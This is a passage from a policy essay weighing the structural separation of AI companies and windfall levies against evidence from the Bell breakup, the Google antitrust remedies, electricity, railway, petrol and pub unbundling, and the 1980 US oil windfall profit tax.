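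Those investors are very large. *Big Tech's Anthropic Bonanza • Jensen's Path Back* (Siegler, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Amazon and Google would own about 28% of Anthropic after its stock market listing. That stake was worth roughly $490 billion at Anthropic's first-day closing price. *Nvidia equity investments hit $99bn in two years* (Dina, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's equity investments reached $99 billion, fourteen times their value a year earlier. About half of that is in private companies, many of which buy NVIDIA's chips.

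Anthropic can now sell shares to the public, so a ban on new investment from cloud companies would hurt it much less than it would have in 2023. The ban would hurt a new company trying to follow Anthropic's path much more. Separation would therefore probably bring in more companies behind the frontier, where training is cheaper, but make the frontier harder for them to reach. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (2018) also predicts few racers at the top, since only the most competitive teams take part in the winner-takes-all contest it describes.

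Having fewer companies at the frontier might make an AI race safer, but leaving those companies with less money might not. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each company more resources always speeds up the race, but it makes the race more dangerous only if the number of companies is above a critical number. Below that number, companies spend enough of the extra money on safety to reduce the danger. Nobody knows whether the industry is below it, so it is hard to say whether taking money away from three or four leading developers would make the race safer.

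Cross-investment may also soften rivalry a little. *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) describes the stakes as hedges on the big companies' own AI work. If Google owns 14% of a rival that wins, it loses less by coming second. In Tan's example, the stake raises the smallest prize for which Google would deploy first from 20 to about 23, so forcing Google to sell it would remove only a weak restraint.

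Separating models from applications raises a different problem, which is that a model's supplier may spend too little on safety because its customers keep part of the benefit. Tsoy (2026) models this in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, where one supplier sells its language model to several competing businesses. Competition pushes those businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, but a business that only builds applications can't retrain the underlying model.

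### Rivals abroad

American law can split American companies and tax their shares, but it has little power over a developer in China. Suppose two American and two foreign companies compete on equal terms, and a levy then takes half the gross prize from the Americans alone. In the contest model, the Americans stop spending, and total spending falls from 75 to 50, all of it foreign. This exaggerates the effect of a levy because real companies aren't equal, and the best Chinese model was about three months behind the American leader in December 2026.

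A lead of a few months gives American policymakers some room to act, but policies that use it up could reduce safety. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a smaller lead means a lower safety level when every team knows who is ahead. Separation could shrink the American lead if newly independent developers trained on less compute, and a levy could shrink it by making capital more expensive. Either policy might still be worth adopting, but its designers would have to weigh this effect against its benefits.

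Foreign rivals also limit the remedies that work best in the models. A windfall clause that every competitor must sign would not take effect if a Chinese developer refused. Gan finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they published every capability finding immediately, because no lab could then get ahead. But Gan's model leaves out foreign labs, which would also read the findings.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing frontier development so that safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, both countries could have reason to slow down without a shared law or levy, provided they believed the danger was high and each could see what the other was building before a secret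 lead grew too large.

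## What studies of the Bell breakup found

Models of prices and races can't settle whether splitting a large company increases or reduces invention in its industry. Real breakups might, but there are very few of them. The Bell System, the telephone monopoly that AT&T ran until 1984, is the only monopolist the United States has broken up in the past century under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, its law against monopolisation.

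### The Bell System and its bottleneck

In 1974 Bell employed about a million people, and its revenue was 1.7% of American GDP, a larger share than Apple's in 2020. It was as vertically integrated as Google is now. Its local operating companies provided more than 85% of local telephone service. Its subsidiary AT&T Long Lines had 85% of the long-distance market, and Western Electric made 82% of the country's telephone equipment. Bell Laboratories, the research arm, had invented the transistor and the solar cell.

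Bell's rivals needed its local network. A competitor could build a better telephone, but nobody would buy it if Bell refused to connect it. A long-distance company could reach callers only through Bell's local lines. Competitors complained about such refusals for years, and in 1974 the Justice Department sued Bell. The department also accused Bell's local companies of steering most of their equipment orders to Western Electric.

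Foreclosure made more sense for Bell than the Chicago School's argument suggests, because regulators capped what Bell could charge for local service. That gave Bell a reason to take its profit in equipment and long-distance calls, where the rules were looser. The same regulators were supposed to stop Bell from excluding rivals, so the strength of this motive is debatable.

AT&T agreed to a settlement in January 1982, and the split took effect on 1 January 1984. The local operating companies became seven independent regional companies, known as the Baby Bells, while AT&T kept long-distance service, Western Electric and Bell Labs. The Baby Bells had to give every long-distance company equal access to their lines and could not manufacture equipment. The settlement combined structural separation with an access rule.

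The Baby Bells soon bought more of their equipment from other suppliers. Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986, and the number of American companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987.

### More patents, mostly from other companies

*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) measures the effect on invention by counting patents by inventors living in the United States. The patent office sorts inventions into thousands of narrow technology groups. Watzinger and Schnitzer identified 232 groups in which Bell had received at least five patents between 1965 and 1974, before the lawsuit could have changed its behaviour. They compared these with 6,144 neighbouring groups in which Bell had done little or nothing. In digital transmission, for example, data switching networks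 were among the 232 groups and Morse code equipment was among the neighbours.

Patenting in Bell's fields and the neighbouring fields grew at similar rates from 1970 until the settlement. From 1982 to 1990, Bell's fields produced 19% more patents a year (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%) than they would have if patenting in both groups had kept growing at the same rate. The increase came to about 1,065 patents a year, or 2.6% of all patents granted to American inventors.

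A few of the neighbouring groups used for comparison, such as routing data through networks, also belong to telecommunications, so 19% is an underestimate if the breakup encouraged inventors there too. Another group, Morse code equipment, would have been easy to outpace in the 1980s even without the breakup, which could make the estimate too high. The best reason to trust the result despite these problems is that the two sets had moved together for twelve years.

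Companies other than Bell produced the whole increase in patenting. About 37% of it came from companies and inventors with no earlier patents, and about half came from those already patenting in the same part of the field. Many capable inventors had evidently been waiting for a chance to sell to the local telephone companies.

Many people at the time expected the breakup to ruin Bell Labs. To test this, Watzinger and Schnitzer compared Bell and its successors with a weighted mix of IBM (49%), Kodak (40%) and General Electric (11%), whose combined patent record had matched Bell's before the settlement. Bell and its successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this mix, a drop of 24%. But their most important patents, those in the top 10% of their field by later citations, rose by about 16 a year, or 37%. IBM is a slightly awkward comparison because the government dropped a separate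 antitrust case against it on the day it announced the Bell settlement. If that encouraged IBM to invent more, Bell's decline looks larger than it was.

Economists would expect a monopolist to hold back some inventions because new products reduce sales of its old ones. Bell Labs developed an answering machine in 1934, but AT&T's managers kept it secret, fearing that customers would make fewer calls if their calls might be recorded. In a shorter article on the breakup, Schnitzer and Watzinger add that Finns could buy mobile phones two years before Americans could, although Bell had developed many of the underlying technologies.

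### Could something else explain the rise?

Research spending rose along with patents. Among telecommunications companies outside the Bell System, it went from about 4% of sales to about 6% in 1983, while comparable industries showed no such jump. This suggests that companies were not just filing more patents in response to legal changes, namely the start of software patents in 1981 and the opening of a new federal patent court in 1982. Excluding all software and data-processing patents still leaves a rise of 16%.

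Bell's scientists worked on some subjects that had little to do with telephones, and a boom in one of those could have distorted the count. Watzinger and Schnitzer therefore redefined the field using the patents of foreign telephone companies such as Ericsson and Nokia, and got similar results. The increase was also largest in the technologies closest to telecommunications, as expected if the breakup caused it.

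Watzinger and Schnitzer also studied the 1911 breakup of Standard Oil. Standard had used its pipelines and contracts with railways to shut out rival refiners, and a court split it into 34 companies. Patenting in oil-related fields then rose 15% relative to neighbouring fields. This evidence is weaker, because early records rarely show who owned a patent. Watzinger and Schnitzer counted a field as oil-related if the word "oil" appeared in a patent's title or its owner's name in the 1930s. That selects fields in which oil inventors were still active twenty years later, so some of the measured growth may come from how the fields were chosen.

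### Prices and productivity

*Efficiency and Productivity*, by Crandall, Nadiri and colleagues, includes early evidence on what customers paid. Crandall's figures, adjusted for inflation, show that local rates rose 21% between 1983 and 1988 while interstate long-distance rates fell 40%. The average price of telephone service barely changed. Much of the shift happened because regulators moved part of the cost of local lines from long-distance companies to a monthly charge on customers. Households that rarely called another state probably ended up worse off.

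These figures are a poor test of the double mark-up because regulators still set nearly all the prices. Equipment prices are more informative, since the Baby Bells could now choose among suppliers. After the breakup, the price of digital switches, which route calls, fell about twice as fast as before.

Crandall found no sign that separating the companies had made them less efficient. Output per hour of work kept growing at about 5% a year, as it had in the 1960s and 1970s. A broader measure, which also counts capital and materials, grew by 3.2% a year from 1984 to 1987, compared with 3.9% from 1971 to 1983. He suspected that changes to the companies' accounts in 1984 had exaggerated the slowdown, and warned that the data were imperfect.

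*The Dynamics of Productivity in the Telecommunications Equipment Industry* (Olley and Pakes, 1996) found that productivity among equipment factories grew faster after deregulation, mainly because capital moved to the more productive ones. According to their 1992 working paper of the same title, the average factory did not improve any faster than before. Unproductive factories shrank or closed and productive ones expanded, which would have been much harder while Western Electric had a guaranteed customer. The breakup doesn't explain all of the gain, because regulators had started opening the equipment market before 1984.

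### The 1956 decree, which left Bell whole

The government had tried to split Bell once before, in 1949, when it sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and divide Western Electric into three competing companies. The Defense Department, which depended on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied on Bell's behalf, and the government settled in January 1956. Bell kept all its businesses but had to license its 7,820 existing patents, about 1.3% of all American patents then in force, free of charge and stay out of every industry except telecommunications.

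Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, found that the 1956 consent decree led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. In their 2017 working paper, they compared 4,533 Bell patents with patents of the same age and type that other inventors had cited equally often before the lawsuit. From 1955 to 1960, other companies cited Bell's patents 17% more often than the comparison implied. Small, young companies and individual inventors increased their citations by 32%, and everyone else by about 6%.

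Three large companies, General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, already had licensing agreements with Bell and gained nothing from the decree. Their citations didn't change, which suggests that the free licences caused the increase among other companies.

About 42% of Bell's patents were in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was meant to open up, but inventors there hardly responded. Bell's local companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. A witness told Congress at the time that the right to manufacture a product is of little use without a market for it.

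The results of the Bell decree are a warning for anyone who wants access rules instead of separation. The decree gave everyone the same access to Bell's technology, but the results depended on what else Bell controlled. Outside telecommunications, the decree also kept Bell from competing with the people who used its patents, so those industries in effect got both an access rule and a separation. Telecommunications got only the access rule, and Bell still had a motive to exclude the people who used its patents there.

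The lesson is limited, though, because the 1956 rule covered patents and not the local network. The neutrality rule that Ramzanali and Rajan propose for AI models would cover the input that rivals need. Windsurf could reach its own customers without Anthropic's help, so guaranteed access to Claude would have helped it a lot. A startup building a rival to Google's AI assistant is closer to the position of a 1956 telephone maker, because a right to use Gemini would not give it a place on the phones and in the browser that Google controls.

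### The argument over court-ordered breakups

Crandall became the best-known sceptic of breakups. In 2001 he published an article on "the failure of structural remedies" in monopoly cases. Two years later he and Clifford Winston argued that further regulation would have been enough to open the telephone market.

In 1984, AT&T's local companies became independent and accepted a duty of equal access at the same time, so the patent data can't show which change increased innovation. Watzinger and Schnitzer reply that the Federal Communications Commission, the telephone regulator, had spent decades trying every rule available to it, and that the breakup increased innovation beyond what those rules had achieved. This is good evidence against the rules that regulators wrote, but weaker evidence against a stricter rule.

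Sceptics also doubt that a court can break up a working company without wrecking it. The economists John Kwoka and Tommaso Valletti answer that companies routinely sell or spin off their own divisions, so the task is more familiar than it sounds. Two judges recently considered that objection in cases against Google, and both decided against a breakup.

### Why Google kept Chrome and Android

In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in internet search. It had paid phone makers, wireless carriers and browser developers billions of dollars to make Google their default search engine. The government asked him to make Google sell its Chrome web browser, and possibly the Android operating system five years later.

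Mehta refused both in September 2025, in *United States v. Google LLC* in the US District Court for the District of Columbia. American courts want strong evidence that a company owes its dominance to its illegal conduct before they break it up, and Mehta found that Google also owed a great deal to the quality of its search engine. Chrome was also not part of the violation. Google had built it in-house, and the illegal contracts concerned other companies' products. The government's economist expected a sale of Chrome to shift only about 7% of the market to rivals.

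Mehta also doubted that Chrome could survive on its own, because it depends on Google's computing infrastructure, security and sign-in systems. He thought a sale would be "incredibly messy and highly risky". Over 80% of Chrome's users live outside the United States, while the case concerned only the American market.

Instead, he banned exclusive distribution contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors. The order lasts six years.

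At the first trial, no witness described AI chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing did. Although Mehta wrote that AI technologies "may yet prove to be game changers", he found that no rival had taken market share from Google and that chatbots were not close to replacing search. He left Chrome with Google for reasons of causation, proportion and practical difficulty. AI had a clearer effect on the rest of the order, where he extended the ban on exclusive deals to the Gemini app so that Google could not carry its dominance from search into AI.

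### Why Google kept its advertising exchange

The advertising case was closer to a textbook vertical separation. Google owns DFP, the software website publishers use to sell advertising space, and AdX, an exchange where advertisers bid for it. Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in 2025 that Google had illegally tied them together. According to PPC Land's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (2026), the government wanted Google to sell AdX, publish the code that decides DFP's auctions and, if necessary, sell the rest of DFP.

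The US Department of Justice argued that without a sale, the court would have to oversee "competition-by-decree" indefinitely and force Google to act against its own interests. Google answered that the government's lead economist had conceded, under questioning from the judge, that well-designed and well-enforced conduct rules would make a sale unnecessary.

Brinkema agreed with Google in September 2026. TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* reports that she called a sale "neither realistic nor needed". Montoya's *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (2026) says Brinkema rejected a breakup because it would be complex, the government had not found a committed buyer, and courts don't usually order divestiture for illegal tying. Montoya, who would have preferred a breakup, thinks the point about buyers was unfair because no serious buyer commits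 before inspecting the business.

AI was a more direct argument against a breakup here than in the search case. Brinkema thought AI could "threaten the stability and growth" of advertising on the open web, even though it had made less progress there than in search. According to Digiday, she also said during the trial that nobody could predict what the market would look like in three to five years, and that appeals might delay a sale for years.

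Her order is an access rule. For six years DFP must work with other exchanges as well as it works with AdX, and Google's tool for smaller advertisers may not favour Google's own exchange. A court-appointed monitor will check compliance. Montoya reports evidence that Google had replaced abandoned tactics with new ones, and considers enforcement the key question. Telephone regulators had much the same problem in the 1960s. The Justice Department praised the order but left itself room to appeal, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

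### Where AI companies resemble Bell

Cloud computing is the part of the AI industry that most resembles the Bell system. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent computing power to developers whose models compete with their own, much as Bell's local companies controlled the lines that its rivals needed. AI also has capable outsiders ready to compete, since many developers are only a few months behind the leaders. Watzinger and Schnitzer suggest that authorities identify such outsiders by looking for companies that already patent in a monopolist's field.

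No AI company controls anything quite like Bell's local network. A household had one telephone line, and it almost always belonged to Bell. AI developers can choose among at least three large clouds, except perhaps when chips are scarce, and can fairly easily switch the models their applications use.

No regulator caps the price of compute or model access, so AI companies lack Bell's special reason to move their profits into a neighbouring market. They may still have the other motives that economists have described, such as keeping out future rivals.

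Bell Labs offers limited reassurance to people who worry about what a breakup would do to Google's AI research. It stayed with AT&T, which still had its long-distance and equipment businesses to pay for research, whereas several of the AI proposals would separate a model developer from the cloud business that helps to fund it. Bell's local companies were also distinct businesses before the split, while Gemini, like Chrome, shares infrastructure with the rest of Google.

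AI separation would probably also take a different legal route. AT&T accepted its breakup in a settlement, and the Google rulings show how hard it is to win one in court. A law such as Ramzanali's cloud bill would not require anyone to prove that a company gained its position illegally, but someone would still have to solve the practical problems that worried Mehta and Brinkema.

The gains from a breakup may also go abroad. The United States had a trade surplus of $1.1 billion in telecommunications equipment in 1978 and a deficit of $2.6 billion in 1988, according to a report to Congress that Watzinger and Schnitzer cite. Watzinger and Schnitzer did not measure who gained and lost overall from the breakup. In AI, the obvious foreign beneficiaries would be Chinese developers, which would trouble American politicians far more than imports of Swedish telephone switches did.

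Finally, few people in 1984 had reason to fear faster progress in telephones. If separating AI companies also sped up invention, that would be welcome in most applications. At the frontier, however, a 19% increase could leave less time for safety work, the danger that the racing models describe.

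## What studies of unbundling and ownership bans found

The Bell breakup covered the whole United States at once, so no part of the country kept the telephone monopoly for comparison. Electricity allows a better comparison because, from the late 1990s, some states separated power stations from the companies that sell the power and others did not. Lawmakers have also separated railway tracks from trains, oil refiners from petrol stations and brewers from pubs. Economists have estimated how this kind of separation, often called unbundling, affects costs and prices.

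### Electricity became cheaper to produce

In the early 1990s, one utility usually generated a customer's electricity, delivered it and sent the bill. State regulators set prices to cover the utility's costs plus a return on its investments, so a utility that saved money soon had to lower its prices. Most states that restructured the industry made utilities sell at least some of their power stations, and they let the market set the price of power. Generators could then keep what they saved.

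*Do Markets Reduce Costs?* (Fabrizio, Rose and Wolfram, 2007) studied large coal, oil and gas plants from 1981 to 1999. Plants in restructuring states cut staff and other non-fuel spending by 3% to 5% relative to private utilities' plants in other states. Relative to plants owned by cities, cooperatives and the federal government, the cut was 6% to 12%. The smaller estimate may be too low, because utilities elsewhere may also have cut costs in case their own state restructured next. Restructuring had no measurable effect on how much fuel the plants burned.

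These savings came before any separation. Fabrizio and colleagues measured them starting from a state's first formal hearings on restructuring, and plants dropped out of their data once utilities sold them. The estimates therefore show what utilities did when they expected competition. Most of the savings came from plants that had been unusually expensive to run.

Researchers could track nuclear reactors after a sale because the new owners still had to report output. Davis and Wolfram's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012) followed the country's 103 reactors, almost half of which utilities had sold to independent producers. It compared each sold reactor with its earlier record and with the reactors that utilities kept. The sold reactors' performance improved by about 10%, mainly because they spent less time shut down for refuelling and repairs.

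The new owners had a strong reason to keep shutdowns short. At a price of $60 per megawatt-hour, a typical two-reactor plant loses $120,000 for every hour it is shut down. Under the old rules, the utility could pass most of that loss on to its customers. Several of the sold reactors had been closed for a year or more in the late 1990s and might have recovered under any owner, but the results are similar without them. *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019) confirms the gain with more years of data.

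Engineers at each US utility used to choose which power plants to run, mostly for their own area. Between 1999 and 2012, many areas joined regional markets in which the cheapest available plants run first, whoever owns them. Cicala (2022), in *Imperfect Markets versus Imperfect Regulation in US Electricity Generation*, compared hourly costs in areas that had joined with those in areas that had not yet done so. Production costs fell by 5% after areas joined, and electricity trade between areas rose by 25%.

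Cicala told the American Economic Association that the result showed the value of integrating separate utilities in a common marketplace. So the saving came from closer coordination between companies, and a law that only split them up would not have produced it. The AI equivalent would be a shared market for computing capacity, which none of the main separation proposals would create. Cicala cautions that his figure is an average across regions whose market rules differed widely.

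Splitting a utility can also make it less efficient. Pollitt, Sadeghi and Triebs (2024), in *The Effects of Vertical Separation and Competition*, tried to weigh this loss against the gains from competition. The net effect they found depends on how they model the technology and how many years after the split they count.

### Customers may have paid more

Lower production costs did not lead to lower electricity prices. MacKay and Mercadal (2022), in *Deregulation, Market Power, and Prices*, matched each of 78 utilities in restructured states with three utilities of similar size and fuel mix in states that kept regulation. Prices in the two groups had moved together before restructuring. From 2000 to 2016, fuel costs in the restructured areas fell by $6.90 per MWh relative to the matched utilities, while the retail price rose by $7.90. The gap between price and fuel cost grew by about $15, or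 19% of the 1999 price. About $9 of this came from the wholesale market, where generators sell to the companies that supply homes and businesses.

MacKay and Mercadal blame a lack of competition. Utilities tended to sell all their power stations to one buyer, and few new generators entered, so the wholesale business was about as concentrated in 2015 as in 1995. In many places, restructuring replaced a price-regulated monopoly with a dominant generator that could charge as much as buyers would pay. The gap between price and cost grew most in states with little potential competition.

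Separation was often a formality at first. Many utilities moved their power stations into a company with the same parent and signed contracts to keep buying power from it. Some states also capped retail prices for several years. The average price rise was $3.90 per MWh from 2000 to 2005 but $12.60 from 2006 to 2011, once the caps had ended and more of the power came from unrelated companies.

There are several reasons to doubt the size of this estimate. The states that restructured were different to begin with, since their prices were already about a third higher than the others'. The measured gap between price and fuel cost also has to cover wages, power lines and the cost of building plants. But MacKay and Mercadal checked several other explanations and found none that fitted as well as market power. Knowledge Problem's *Have Electricity Prices Risen Due to Market Power?* reports an objection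 from the economist James Bushnell, who notes that many things have pushed up California's prices. Without California, he says, the price increases in restructured states don't look very different from those in states that kept their utilities whole.

The price rise is therefore less certain than the fall in costs. But even if Bushnell is right, customers in restructured states received little of the savings.

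### Why California did worse than the East

*Vertical Arrangements, Market Structure, and Competition* (2008), by Bushnell, Erin Mansur and Celeste Saravia, gives the best explanation of why some restructured markets performed better than others. It compares California in the summer of 1999 with New England and with PJM, a market centred on Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland. Many generators in the two eastern markets had already committed to supply power at fixed prices, either to their own retail customers or under long-term contracts. Generators in California had made few such commitments.

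Suppose a generator can produce 100 MWh at a fuel cost of $30 per MWh, and the market price is $40. If it holds back 10 MWh, the price rises to $45. With no contracts, holding back raises its profit from $1,000 to $1,350. If it has already sold 80 MWh at a fixed $40, it earns the higher price on only 10 MWh, and its profit falls from $1,000 to $950, so it does better by running at full capacity.

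Bushnell, Mansur and Saravia simulated the eastern markets with and without these commitments. Without them, prices would have been far higher than they actually were, and generation would have cost over 45% more than with them. MacKay and Mercadal note that during California's crisis a year later, no generator had even 10% of the market, yet generators charged around twice their costs. Even a small seller can push up the price when supply is tight and customers can't wait.

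The same could happen with AI compute. A cloud company gains much less from a shortage if it has already sold most of its capacity at fixed prices than if it rents by the hour. A breakup that cancelled long-term contracts could therefore raise developers' costs even if it created more independent suppliers.

### Railways and the cost of coordination

Several European countries have put railway tracks and trains under different companies, while most of Japan's passenger railways own both. Mizutani and Uranishi (2013), in *Does Vertical Separation Reduce Cost?*, estimated the total costs of 30 railways in 23 European and East Asian countries from 1994 to 2007, allowing for differences in traffic, wages and other prices. Separation lowered costs on lines with few trains and raised them on busy ones.

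This is probably because a busy railway needs constant coordination. Repairs that overrun on a quiet line may hold up one or two trains, but on a crowded line they can disrupt the timetable for the rest of the day, and with separate owners somebody has to decide who pays. Britain's railway employs people to work out which company caused each delay. The comparison is imperfect, because some of the busiest integrated railways are Japanese and may run cheaply for reasons unrelated to who owns the track.

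AI has both kinds of customer. A startup that rents a few servers to run its application needs little from the cloud company beyond reliable machines. A developer training a frontier model may use tens of thousands of chips for weeks at a time, and engineers at both companies have to deal with failures as they happen. OpenAI and Anthropic have managed this with cloud companies they don't own, so separation is workable even here, though it may cost more than Google's integrated arrangement.

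### Petrol stations and pubs

Six American states and the District of Columbia restricted oil refiners from running their own petrol stations. Independent dealers had lobbied for these "divorcement" laws because they bought petrol from the same refiners that competed with them. *Regulatory Restrictions on Vertical Integration and Control* (Vita, 2000) compared petrol prices in these places with prices in other states, allowing for differences in local costs and demand. It found that the laws added about 2.6 cents to the price of a gallon and cost drivers more than $100 million a year. States with such laws may have differed in ways the comparison missed, but a price increase is what one would expect if refiners and dealers each added their own mark-up.

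Britain imposed a larger separation on its brewers. In 1989 the competition authority concluded that the big brewers restricted competition by owning pubs, which mostly sold their owner's beer. The government limited how many pubs a large brewer could keep tied to its own products, and the brewers eventually gave up about 14,000. *Beer and the Tie* (Slade, 1998) found that beer prices rose afterwards and concluded that the forced sales had contributed. This evidence is weaker than the comparisons between American states because the limit applied to all the national brewers at once.

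The pubs often stayed tied, too. Many went to new companies that owned pubs but didn't brew, and these companies signed supply contracts with the large brewers. Drinkers could end up with the same beer while another company took a margin on it.

### Openreach, where one owner kept both businesses

BT, Britain's former state telephone monopoly, owned the lines into most homes and sold broadband over them. Its rivals needed the same lines and complained of slow and unequal service. In 2005 BT accepted functional separation to avoid a wider competition inquiry that could have led to a breakup. Its new division, Openreach, began work in January 2006 with its own management. Openreach had to offer BT's retail business and outside companies access to the lines on the same terms and through the same ordering systems.

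Rivals were using their own equipment on a few hundred thousand of BT's lines at the end of 2005 and on more than five million three years later. Openreach was not the only cause of this growth, because the price of renting a line had fallen shortly before it opened. No comparable part of Britain kept the old arrangement, so Openreach's effect can't be estimated cleanly.

Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven (2015), in *Unbundling the Incumbent*, compared local areas that new competitors entered with areas they did not. Entry did little to increase the number of homes with broadband, but it led to faster connections. This is evidence for giving rivals access on fair terms, which does not by itself require a separate division.

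Ofcom, the communications regulator, decided in 2016 that the arrangement had not gone far enough because BT could still favour its own retail business when deciding where and how to invest in the network. Ofcom did not force a sale. BT kept ownership of Openreach but agreed in 2017 to make it a legally distinct company with its own board.

Functional separation of an AI developer would probably have the same problem. A regulator could check whether Anthropic's model division gave Windsurf the same price and response time as Claude Code. It would be much harder to tell whether Anthropic had trained its next model to suit Claude Code or to meet the needs of most customers.

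### Lafontaine and Slade's review

The best-known review of this research, *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries* (2007), is unfavourable to separation. Lafontaine and Slade looked at studies of many industries and concluded that customers usually benefit when companies choose to integrate, including in many concentrated industries. They also concluded, partly from Vita's petrol study and Slade's pub study, that legal bans on integration usually hurt consumers. They wanted competition authorities to prove harm before acting against a vertical arrangement.

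That last conclusion is about laws that stop companies from owning their retail outlets, and it applies much less to a law that would separate a cloud company from a model developer. Electricity and railways are closer comparisons for the cloud, and the results there are mixed.

The petrol studies are more relevant to separating models from applications. A refiner that supplied independent dealers while running its own stations was in much the same position as Anthropic when it supplied models to Windsurf while selling Claude Code. The laws protected the dealers, but drivers paid more for petrol. That is a serious concern for the AI Now Institute's proposal to keep model companies out of other AI markets.

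However, petrol stations sell nearly the same product, so drivers lose little but convenience when an independent dealer closes, whereas an independent application developer may have a better idea that nobody else is working on. Vita measured prices, which would not reveal the loss of a product that never reached the market. The Bell studies counted inventions and found an increase.

The review's findings also apply more to typical companies than to dominant ones with reasons to exclude rivals. Most businesses that own their suppliers or shops do so because it saves money, so a study of many of them will find that integration usually helps, even if a few use it mainly to keep competitors out. The case for separating AI companies depends on showing that they are among those few.

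### What made the difference

The US electricity price estimate includes California, which also has its own row because its crisis shows what happened when generators had few long-term commitments.

| Industry | What the law or regulator separated | Effect on cost | Effect on price | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US electricity | Power stations from the utilities that sell power | Non-fuel costs down 3–12% before the sales; production costs down 5% with regional markets; reactor performance up about 10% after sale | Up about $8 per MWh, though Bushnell disputes it | Few local rivals; market pricing arrived at the same time |
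| California electricity | The same | No separate estimate | Around twice generators' costs during the crisis | Tight supply; few fixed-price commitments |
| Railways | Track from trains | Down on quiet networks, up on busy ones | No estimate | Busy lines need close coordination |
| US petrol | Refiners from petrol stations | No estimate | Up about 2.6 cents a gallon | Dealers sold much the same product |
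| British pubs | Large brewers from many of their pubs | No estimate | Up | New owners signed supply contracts with brewers |
| British broadband | BT's network from its retail business, under one owner | No estimate | No clean estimate; connections became faster | Equal access and cheaper line rental |

Contracts could make a separation work better or defeat it. Fixed-price commitments made before a shortage kept eastern electricity prices down. Contracts between sister companies left American utilities almost as integrated as before, and contracts between brewers and pub owners had a similar effect in Britain. An AI separation law would therefore need to distinguish between contracts that stabilize prices and contracts that restore the old ties. It could let a developer keep a long-term, fixed-price compute deal while forbidding terms that give a former owner priority access to the developer's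 models. It is unclear whether a large customer could negotiate a long-term price at all under Ramzanali's cloud bill, which requires public prices and bans volume discounts.

The number of rivals mattered most where separation also ended price regulation. When a utility sold its power stations to a single buyer, customers lost the regulator's protection without gaining a competitive market. Separating Amazon, Microsoft and Google from their AI models would also leave the same three companies leading the cloud market, so the electricity results give reason to doubt that it would make compute cheaper. They are only weak evidence that it would raise prices, because no regulator sets cloud prices now.

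Separation cost more on busy railways because they required close coordination, and the nearest equivalent in AI is frontier training. Ramzanali's exemption for private clouds would let the richest developers avoid this cost, so smaller rivals would bear most of it, even though the rule is meant to help them.

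## What windfall taxes, public funds and dividends have achieved

Governments have much more experience taxing unusually large profits, mostly from oil and gas, than splitting companies up. Some of these taxes raised far less than expected. How well each tax worked depended mainly on how prices changed after it became law and on how it treated companies' costs.

### The American oil tax of 1980

The US government capped the price of American oil from 1971. By 1979 the oldest oil sold for about $6 a barrel, while uncontrolled oil sold for about $18.50. President Carter decided to lift the caps, but many in Congress would not accept this unless the public got part of the extra money. The compromise was the crude oil windfall profit tax, which Carter signed in April 1980.

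The Congressional Research Service's *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of the 1980s* explains that the tax, despite its name, applied to the gap between a barrel's selling price and a base price that rose with inflation, not to profits. If a large company sold a barrel of old oil for $32.37, the average world price in 1980, it owed about $13.69, which was 70% of the amount above the $12.81 base price. Congress taxed newly discovered oil at a much lower rate because it wanted companies to keep looking for it.

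Congress's own forecasters expected the tax to raise $393 billion between 1980 and 1990. It raised $80 billion.

| Fiscal year | Forecast ($ billion) | Collected ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 21.0 | 16.9 |
| 1983 | 35.1 | 15.7 |
| 1985 | 39.5 | 5.1 |
| 1987 | 52.5 | Less than 0.1 |

The forecasters had assumed that oil would keep getting more expensive, but its price fell while inflation pushed up the base price, which reached $19.54 for old oil in 1988. The average world price that year was $13.25, so there was no windfall left to tax. Companies could also deduct the tax from their taxable income, which cost the Treasury about $37 billion in income tax. Overall, the government gained about $38 billion.

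The US windfall profit tax on oil probably reduced domestic production by about 2%. The Congressional Research Service estimated the loss from 1980 to 1986 at 1.2% to 4.8%, depending on how strongly producers respond to price. Rao (2018), in *Taxes and US Oil Production*, measured that response using records of individual wells. When the price after tax fell by 10%, output fell by 3% to 4%, which suggests a loss in the lower part of that range. Few producers shut their wells, and Rao found no sign that they moved production to places where they would owe less.

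The tax was also burdensome to administer. Anyone with a share in the oil from a property was liable, so about a million people and organisations counted as producers. After 1986 they still had to file the forms, although the tax raised almost nothing. Congress repealed it in August 1988, when the oil industry was struggling and imports were rising. The Congressional Research Service doubts that Congress would have repealed it if it had still been raising significant revenue.

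The sponsors' $7 trillion estimate for Senator Sanders's AI fund has a similar weakness to the 1980 forecast. It depends on mid-2026 share prices, which may not last.

### The energy levies of 2022

Oil and gas prices rose sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and European governments soon spent heavily to help households with their energy bills. The European Union told its members to tax the surplus profits of oil, gas, coal and refining companies, or to adopt an equivalent measure. Surplus profit was any profit more than 20% above a company's average for 2018 to 2021, and the minimum tax rate was 33%. A company that averaged €100 million in profit over those years and made €300 million in 2022 would have a surplus of €180 million and owe at least €59 million.

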